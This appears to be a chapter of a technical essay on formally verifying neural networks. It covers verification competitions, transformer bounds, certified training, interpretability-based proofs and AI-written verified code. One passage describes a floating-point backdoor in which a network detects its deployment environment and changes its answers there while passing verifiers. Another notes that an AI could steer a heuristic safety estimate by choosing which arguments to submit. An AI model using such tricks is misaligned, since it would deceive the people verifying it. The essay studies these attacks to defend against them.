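These questions can all be settled given enough time, unlike the undecidable questions about programs with unlimited memory. The only way to find out how long a particular network will take is to run a verification tool on it.

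### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. There are 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as a strong left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

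The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the standard set had 186 combinations of network and property, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found inputs that violate it in the other 47.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and names α,β-CROWN as the winner. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the main track had 24 sets of problems with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. Each tool ran on rented hardware of equal cost, with an average limit of about 140 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. About a third of the questions concerned tiny text classifiers, and it settled 91% of the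 rest.

The properties included error limits for networks that look up database records, stability of a drone controller, and limits on power lines. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
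| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

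The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the input region that a proof must cover. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only one pixel. In another set, where the winner settled 99 of 100 questions, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

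Success rates also depend on which questions the organisers include. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out pictures that plain linear bounds can handle, so its 80% success rate understates how often tools succeed on ordinary pictures. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without branching proved nothing in that set, but on a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner.

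The tools make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN received one. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody can tell from the competition whether ACT was right, because that set excluded nearly all questions with known counterexamples, and a tool that approved everything would have got the same score. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

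A verifier of this kind is a large program that people have to trust, unlike the small proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. Ladner and colleagues mention a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that another program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, and checkable proofs would mean that nobody had to rely on its code.

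### Why transformers are harder

A transformer combines information from different positions in a text through attention. For each position, it scores every position it may draw on. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one using softmax, the same exponential formula that produces the next-token probabilities. Then it takes a weighted average of the values stored at those positions.

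Each of these steps loosens the bounds. The scores are sums of products in which both factors depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1, any linear upper bound on $ab$ is at least 1 at $a=b=0$, where the product is 0.

Softmax causes a different problem. Suppose there are two positions whose scores both lie between −1 and 1. The weight of the first is

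$$w_1=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

Interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent, so it puts this weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the fraction as $1/(1+e^{s_2-s_1})$ gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88. But if the tool keeps a separate range for each weight, it no longer accounts for the weights adding up to 1. Suppose both positions store the value 10. Their weighted average is always 10, but the tool computes a range from 2.4 to 17.6 and passes that range to the next layer.

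More detailed descriptions can track such connections, but they take longer to compute with. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. A richer version can, but existing implementations need exponential time to extract the final ranges, so Winninger and colleagues look for a faster approximation.

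The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The questions allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 out of 255, yet the winning tool still left 77 of the 200 questions undecided.

Work on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has gone further by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's next token, out of 50,257 possibilities, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of two. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some false certificates. Tests found none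 with a factor of two, though that doesn't prove that none exist.

Some openly published language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Memory is part of what makes models this large hard to verify. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), standard implementations have to fit the weights and the bounds' coefficients on a single chip. Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several chips. This allows larger calculations, but the bounds still get looser with every layer.

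A proof for a frontier model would also have to cover much more than a small neighbourhood of one prompt. Changing the internal numbers by 0.002 doesn't normally turn one word into another, so such a neighbourhood may contain no other prompt that a user could type. A proof about that neighbourhood also covers only a single token, whereas a reply can contain thousands. No current tool comes close to proving that no prompt will make a frontier model give a certain kind of reply.

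### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can make verification easier by including it in training. Singh (2025) describes how an analysis like the ones above can guide the updates to a network's weights. One common method, certified training, computes the worst error that the bounds allow near each training picture and tries to reduce it. The networks in one of the 2026 sets come from a version of this that minimises

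$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on the most damaging changes that a quick search can find, and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is the worst error that interval arithmetic can't rule out. A larger $\lambda$ gives the network tighter bounds but less freedom to fit the data.

Ladner and colleagues report the standard and certified accuracy of such networks. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy also requires a proof that the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

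| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so certified training lowers accuracy by around ten percentage points for the smaller change and more than thirty for the larger one. Even the larger change, 8/255, is hard for a person to see.

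The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the normal one but has a lower certified accuracy. It could still be the more robust of the two if most of the 14.3% of pictures on which the tool ran out of time are in fact safe. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training. Nobody has published comparable figures for a language model, so it is unknown whether the method could work for one with an acceptable amount of computation.

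### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives two technical objections to proofs about model weights. One is that even a model with only a few billion parameters is "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify". For language models, the results so far support him, and Omohundro has conceded much the same about transformers. The VGG-16 proofs show that tools can sometimes verify a network with 138 million parameters, but those proofs concern small changes to individual pictures.

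His other objection is that most proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. He says that if a proof ignores the difference, its conclusions will be "completely irrelevant".

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a verifier's results wrong. They found inputs to an existing network that violated robustness claims a supposedly complete verifier had approved. They also constructed networks that caused another verifier to give wrong results. They recommended that verifiers model rounding accurately, or at least allow for the worst-case rounding error.

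Many tools now do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the resulting bounds are correct for the network computed with real numbers but may not hold for the deployed network, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. The paper gives the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$. In standard 64-bit arithmetic with downward rounding, adding from left to right gives 0, because there aren't enough digits to store $2^{53}+1$. In the order $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$, the answer is 1.

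Careful rounding helps only if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network. If it adds from left to right, it stores the first sum as a range from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+2$ and ends with a range from 0 to 2, which contains both 0 and 1. In the other order, no rounding occurs and the range contains only 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that the deployed network may produce. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

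An attacker can turn this into a backdoor. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such sums to detect where they are running. The networks change their answers in the targeted environment and behave normally everywhere else. The attack worked against every verifier they tested. Unlike Jia and Rinard's attack, it doesn't require the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision. Running the verifier with unlimited precision wouldn't help, because it would still analyse a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

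There are several possible repairs. Developers could fix the order of all additions and have the verifier follow it, at some cost in speed. They could also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a promising alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit. Or a verifier could allow for every order at once. When a computer adds $n$ numbers, with a relative rounding error of at most $u$ at each step, the total error is at most about

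$$(n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|,$$

whatever the order. In the example above, this margin is at least 4, which is wide enough to include both answers. The tool would then report that it can't approve the network, which is what it should do.

For ordinary networks, whether the margin is acceptable depends partly on the precision of the sums. With 4,096 terms and 32-bit sums, it is about 0.02% of the terms' total size. With 16-bit sums, it would be about twice their total size, making the bound useless. The margins also accumulate over the layers. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness for deployed networks is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness, and they know of no existing method that achieves it when the order of operations varies at random.

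The competition has had a milder form of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both results as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. If only the output misses, by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that reported the property as proven aren't penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results may still depend on which software runs the network.

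Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that a proof about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to the deployed network, but "completely irrelevant" is too strong. If the proof shows that the correct label leads by a wide margin, and the rounding error provably stays below that margin, the conclusion also holds for the deployed network. The gap between the proof and the deployed network is most dangerous when the network's supplier might be trying to deceive the verifier, which is when Tegmark and Omohundro most want to rely on proof.

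### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same when the picture changes slightly, so a classifier that labels every picture "frog" is perfectly robust. Somebody still has to judge whether the label is correct. Certified accuracy includes that judgement, but only for test pictures that people have already labelled.

The proof also covers only the neighbourhood. If a cat picture passes at 2/255, the network may still fail when the cat turns its head or the light dims, because these changes alter many pixels by far more than 2/255. Some research, including *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), therefore studies global robustness, which concerns nearby pairs of inputs anywhere, not just around one picture. Global robustness can't require every such pair to get the same label, because a classifier that uses more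 than one label has to switch between them somewhere.

The text classifiers in the competition show how much a proven property can differ from the one people care about. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the designers wrote several variants, used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. A proof establishes that a small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box. Most points in the box may also not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refuted properties don't necessarily mean that the classifier would get 662 questions wrong.

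Another set concerns networks that generate pictures of a car at a requested distance. The specification checks the distance with a second network that estimates it from the picture. A proof therefore shows only that the two networks agree to within a stated error, not that the picture contains a car at that distance.

The ACAS Xu requirements have a clearer meaning because the network's inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can express "far away and much slower" as ranges of distance and speed. A language model's inputs are tokens, and nobody knows how to write "this reply would help somebody build a weapon" as inequalities about them.

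## Proofs that rest on understanding how the network works

A tool like α,β-CROWN doesn't use any explanation of how a network works. A trained network comes without the invariants that the seL4 team had, but it may have structure that can be discovered. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that structure by studying how a trained network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activity. Several groups have tried to base proofs, or something close to proofs, on such findings.

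### Rewriting a network as a program

In extraction, researchers replace the network with readable code and then try to prove that code correct. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a tool from Tegmark's group at MIT that extracts the code automatically. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state.

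1. MIPS trains many networks on a task and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so it converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden states, groups them into clusters, and interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers. The network then amounts to a finite lookup table.
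4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them out as Python code.

For the task of adding two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS interpreted them as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. Write $s_i$ and $t_i$ for the digits at position $i$, starting from the right, $c_i$ for the carry and $y_i$ for the output digit. The extracted program makes $y_i$ equal to 1 if an odd number of $s_i$, $t_i$ and $c_i$ are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two of them are. This is the method that children learn at school, and it has a very short proof. At every position

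$$s_i+t_i+c_i=y_i+2c_{i+1}.$$

Multiplying this by $2^i$ and adding up all the positions cancels the carries in between, which shows that the output, together with the last carry, is the sum of the two numbers. The argument works for numbers of any length because the carry has a meaning, which was not apparent from the weights.

Michaud and colleagues manually translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added the necessary assertions. The theorem they proved covers only binary numbers with exactly ten digits, although they write that the routine correctly adds any binary numbers, and Tegmark said "any numbers whatsoever" in his 2023 talk. There are only about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could have tried them all.

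MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. It succeeded at tasks such as adding up the last few numbers in a list and simulating a falling object. It failed to extract a program for addition in any base from 3 to 7, or one that reports the largest number so far. Michaud and colleagues had limited the benchmark to tasks that a network had learned perfectly.

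They identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the clusters were blurred, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Other networks stored information in continuously varying quantities, which don't form clusters at all. MIPS also scales poorly, because to interpret hidden states as $b$ bits it tries all $(2^b)!$ ways of matching clusters to bit strings. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about $2\times10^{13}$ for four.

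A proof about the extracted program doesn't automatically apply to the network, because the two are only known to agree on the recorded examples. On some other input, the network's hidden state might drift away from the clusters. For a network this small, someone could probably extend the proof to the network by choosing a small neighbourhood around each cluster and proving that, whatever the next pair of digits is, every state in it moves into the neighbourhood that the table predicts. With four clusters and four possible pairs of digits, this takes 16 checks of the kind that verification tools already do, plus four for the outputs. The same method can't yet be used on a language model because nobody has such a table for one.

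Tegmark's plan doesn't need this link, because the program would replace the network, but the program must perform about as well. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can write down a larger share of what they know. If he is right, such programs should become easier to get as models improve. Newer models do write much better code, but that doesn't settle the conjecture, because the knowledge they can't write down may be growing too. People, for example, can write complex programs but still can't write down how they recognise a friend's face.

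One could test the conjecture by taking tasks that networks do well and comparing each network's score with that of the best readable program it can write. If Tegmark is right, the difference should shrink as models improve. He doesn't report such a comparison in the talk. The success rates he quotes are for problems that came with a formal specification, and much of what language models are useful for has no such specification.

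### Shorter proofs about the network itself

A compact proof about a trained network uses an explanation of how the network works to avoid running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

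Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. They first proved by hand that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a particular model then gives $b$. They measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

In the explanation they found, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 12, 11, 10 and 5, the head puts about 73% of the weight on 12, 21% on 11, 6% on 10 and almost none on 5, so the network outputs 12.

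| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter. It also lowers the bound, because the proof counts an input as a failure whenever one of its simpler versions fails, even if the model gets the input itself right.

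The third proof also uses the finding that small numbers get little attention. It treats every number well below the largest as whichever such number would be most likely to cause an error, and counts the input as correct only if the model would still answer correctly. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the accuracy it guarantees is much lower.

The bounds look worse as failure rates. The models fail on 0.08% of inputs, but the second proof allows for 4.7%, nearly 60 times as many, and the third for almost 30%. This hardly matters for picking the largest of four numbers, but showing that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in a million replies would require a much tighter bound. The theorems also cover only average accuracy over random inputs, so they don't limit how often a model fails when an attacker chooses the input.

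### Why small errors ruin a short proof

Much of the slack comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, $10y$ and $-10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0. But a proof that bounds each part separately shows only that the sum is at least −10, because it uses the worst case of the first part, where $y$ is 0, and the worst case of the second, where $y$ is 1. The trick in the table fixes some cases of this by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking worst cases, which raises the bound from 35% to 70%.

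This approach works only where somebody knows how the parts of the network are related. The rest of the network looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the noise combining in the worst possible way. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but if nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 100.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied, a table determines how much attention each number receives. The table is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with that pattern causes little error. But computing the whole table makes the proof longer. When they instead simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial. They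 suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small, which would limit how short a useful proof can be.

Models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern tended to get tighter bounds from the same type of proof. The bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this because they work with explanations from any source. In later work on networks that had learned group operations (abstract versions of addition and multiplication), a more detailed explanation also gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

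In all of these cases people wrote the proof strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error of this description at layer $l$, then

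$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. The same recipe would work for any model that has a crosscoder. But the errors compound here too. If every layer can double a difference, 20 layers can multiply it by a million, even if no real input ever causes that. The bounds are informative for some single layers of a small model and vacuous for the model as a whole.

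Part of $\delta_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once, because a proof that treats features one at a time has to bound their joint effect. Adding a penalty when training the crosscoder reduces this overlap. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of what the full description achieved for an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% for one trained with a moderate penalty. Changing how the crosscoder is trained may therefore shorten proofs more than finding better inequalities would.

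*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines explanations with the verification tools of the last section. It searches for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, and proves that the circuit agrees with the full network for every input in a given region. In tests on vision models, the circuits it found had much stronger guarantees than those from standard methods. But each guarantee holds only within its region, and the tools have the same limits on network size as before.

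### Estimates that stay open to revision

If worst-case assumptions about noise are what make short proofs useless, one response is to stop making them. Gross and colleagues suggest this themselves, and the idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a program called a heuristic estimator. A proof verifier stays agnostic until it receives a valid proof. A heuristic estimator always returns a best guess, and revises the guess as people supply arguments. Its default assumption is that two events are independent until somebody points out a connection:

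$$P(A\text{ and }B)\approx P(A)\,P(B).$$

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has a probability of about 0.0785 of being prime. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, about $0.0785^2$ of the numbers in that range, or roughly 6,160, would start a twin pair. The estimate changes when someone points out that if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower that chance again. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by 32%, to about 8,140. The true number is 8,169.

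For $x$ and $x+1$, the same assumption again gives a first estimate of about 6,160 pairs, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Before anyone noticed this, the method would also have assigned probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues explain that this happens because the estimator's probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a connection.

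A great deal of assurance is lost this way. A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, but a heuristic estimate may not survive the next discovery. If each of two safeguards fails once in a million times, the estimate for both failing together is one in a trillion. If they turn out to share a weakness, the true probability could be as high as one in a million. What one gets in return is that such estimates are far easier to find. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could give a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. (They warn against taking the figure too seriously.)

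It also matters who supplies the arguments. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but Christiano and colleagues expect that even a good estimator will sometimes move further from the truth after receiving a valid argument. An AI that chose which valid arguments to submit might therefore be able to steer the estimate, so the people relying on the estimate would have to search for missing arguments themselves. In 2022 they listed six basic properties an estimator should have, including that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates and that proofs should override guesses. They knew of no estimator with all six.

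### From random networks to trained ones

For a neural network, the method tracks averages and correlations. The small network from the last section, $y=\text{relu}(z)+\text{relu}(-z)$, is an example. If $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each unit has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The mean of $y$ is therefore 0.80, which can be calculated without running the network. The two units can never both be positive, so their covariance is −0.16 and the variance of $y$ is 0.36. Ignoring the covariance would leave the mean of $y$ unchanged but give a variance of 0.68, nearly twice the correct value, and that error would make the mean wrong in the next layer.

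Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for whole networks. (An MLP is a network of fully connected layers, without attention.) Their program starts from normally distributed inputs and updates a summary of the activity layer by layer. The simplest summary contains little more than averages. Better versions add covariances and then higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution.

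They prove that, for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the desired error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The guarantee bounds only the average error over random networks, not the error for any particular one.

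The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, the program estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. ARC's earlier work on rare outputs, by Wu and Hilton, used trained transformers, but its estimates were much rougher.

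Trained networks are hard to analyse because training creates correlations that an independence assumption misses. In 2025, researchers at ARC conjectured that reasoning about a network's mechanism can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, if one also knows how training selected the weights. This would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. They suggest splitting the weights into a part that training has shaped and a part that is still effectively random, but leave this to future work. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for random noise and simple games but not for what people type into a chatbot.

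### How much of a large model the explanations cover

Most explanations of language models describe a second network trained to reproduce part of the model's activity. Researchers use this second network because a single neuron in the model usually responds to many unrelated things, and the second network's features are easier to label. Examples include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activity at one layer; transcoders, which imitate one of the model's components; and crosscoders. A proof based on such features is limited by how closely the second network matches the model.

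*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures this match on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple English stories. The score is 1 if replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's version leaves the model's predictions as good as before, and 0 if they become as bad as when that activity is deleted. It averaged more than 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder was small and took less than three hours to train on one graphics chip, so a larger one would presumably do better. But the model is also tiny, about 30,000 times smaller than the largest open ones.

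Those scores are averages over ordinary text, and a proof needs a limit that holds for every input it covers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute such limits with a verification tool. They take a sentence, collect the internal activity that it and its paraphrases produce at a given layer, and draw a region around it. The tool then finds a number $\delta$ such that

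$$|\text{model}(h)-\text{stand-in}(h)|\le\delta$$

for every point $h$ in the region and every component of the output. For GPT-2, the gap was substantial at all layers and grew towards the later ones, where they doubt that the interpretations mean much any more. The looseness of the tool isn't to blame, because the largest differences they could actually find grew as well.

Retraining the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90% at layer 6. Even so, of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three could be proven to stay among the strongest throughout the region. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to small changes. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases, so a faithful stand-in's features would also have to change fairly often. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a stand-in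 can be faithful but incomplete if it lacks a feature for something dangerous that the model can do.

These results cover one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, every output that one layer can produce has to fall inside the region checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked region was still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff think that tighter bounds and retraining could make up the difference, which seems plausible for GPT-2. The resulting guarantee would cover only paraphrases of one sentence, for a model from 2019.

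The feature labels may also be unreliable. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which automatic interpretability scores were about as good for models with random weights as for trained ones, and another in which two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. If a feature depends on the autoencoder's training, it is a poor candidate for an invariant of the model.

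Incomplete explanations are the biggest problem for compact proofs, which must put a worst-case limit on everything the explanation leaves out. For a language model, that is still most of the behaviour in the later layers. Heuristic estimates handle gaps better because they treat unexplained parts as noise instead of assuming the worst, but so far their guarantees only cover untrained networks. Extraction needs only a program that performs the task, not a faithful explanation of the network, which makes it the most likely of these approaches to produce something useful soon. But its automatic successes are with tasks like adding up numbers, for which a programmer could quickly have written the code without a network.

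## Checking each output or action instead of the model

People can ask a language model to write a program and a proof that it is correct, instead of extracting a program from a network's weights. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, nobody has to understand or trust the model that wrote them. A gatekeeper applies the same idea to an AI's actions.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants a program to keep track of its accounts. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a test of how well AI agents write verified software, include a small example of this kind. A person first decides what the program has to do. It needs one function that creates an account, one that reports whether an account exists, and one that reports its balance. The person then writes a specification in Lean. One of its requirements is that, for every account number $i$ and every ledger $L$,

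$$\text{if }\ \text{exists}(i,L)=\text{false},\ \text{ then }\ \text{balance}\big(i,\text{create}(i,L)\big)=0.$$

In other words, a new account starts with a balance of zero.

The AI writes the three functions. It might store the ledger as a list of account numbers and balances. Its create function could leave the list alone if account $i$ is already there, and otherwise add the entry $(i,0)$ at the front. Its balance function could return the amount in the first entry for $i$.

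The AI also has to supply a proof, which can be short here. The requirement concerns only accounts that don't exist yet, and for these the create function adds $(i,0)$ to the front of the list. The balance function then finds that entry first and returns 0.

Lean checks a version of this argument with every step written out. If a step fails, the AI receives the error message and tries again. If it never finds a valid proof, Lean rejects the program, even if the program is correct.

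### Success rates on single functions

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this way of programming vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which people describe what they want in plain language and accept code that may have bugs. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on most of them, usually allowing five attempts per task.

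| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

Part of the difference comes from the tools. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automated solver, while in Lean the AI has to write out more of the proof. Verus also requires a proof that no calculation overflows, an error that the well-known proofs of binary search missed. Dafny lets programs avoid overflow by using unlimited whole numbers, so its lead over Verus comes partly from having easier theorems to prove. Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the solver, which is a far larger program than the kernel that checks proofs in Lean.

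Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. On a set of functions for arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% of the tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark quotes the combined rates and a more impressive figure, a rise from 68% to 96% in one year, on what he acknowledges is an easier task. People had already written the code and the specification for 782 Dafny programs, and the AI only had to get the verifier to accept them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 68% is the share that a single model, Claude 3 Opus, solved in June 2024, whereas 96% is the share that at least one of several models solved in 2025. The best single model reached 89%, which still cut the failures by about two thirds.

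Writing a program that passes its tests is much easier than proving it correct. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues gave 189 Lean tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. It wrote 142 programs that passed all their tests. Given up to 50 attempts at each proof, it proved 29 of them correct. For the other 113, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. On a harder set of 153 tasks, it proved one program correct. These results probably understate what the model can do, because each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens and the model couldn't explore the problem with tools of its own choosing.

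### Whole programs in 2026

Ye and colleagues gave AI agents those tools and set them much larger tasks. Their test has 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Agents had 90 minutes for each project and got credit only for proving every specification, because an unproved one may mean the code is wrong.

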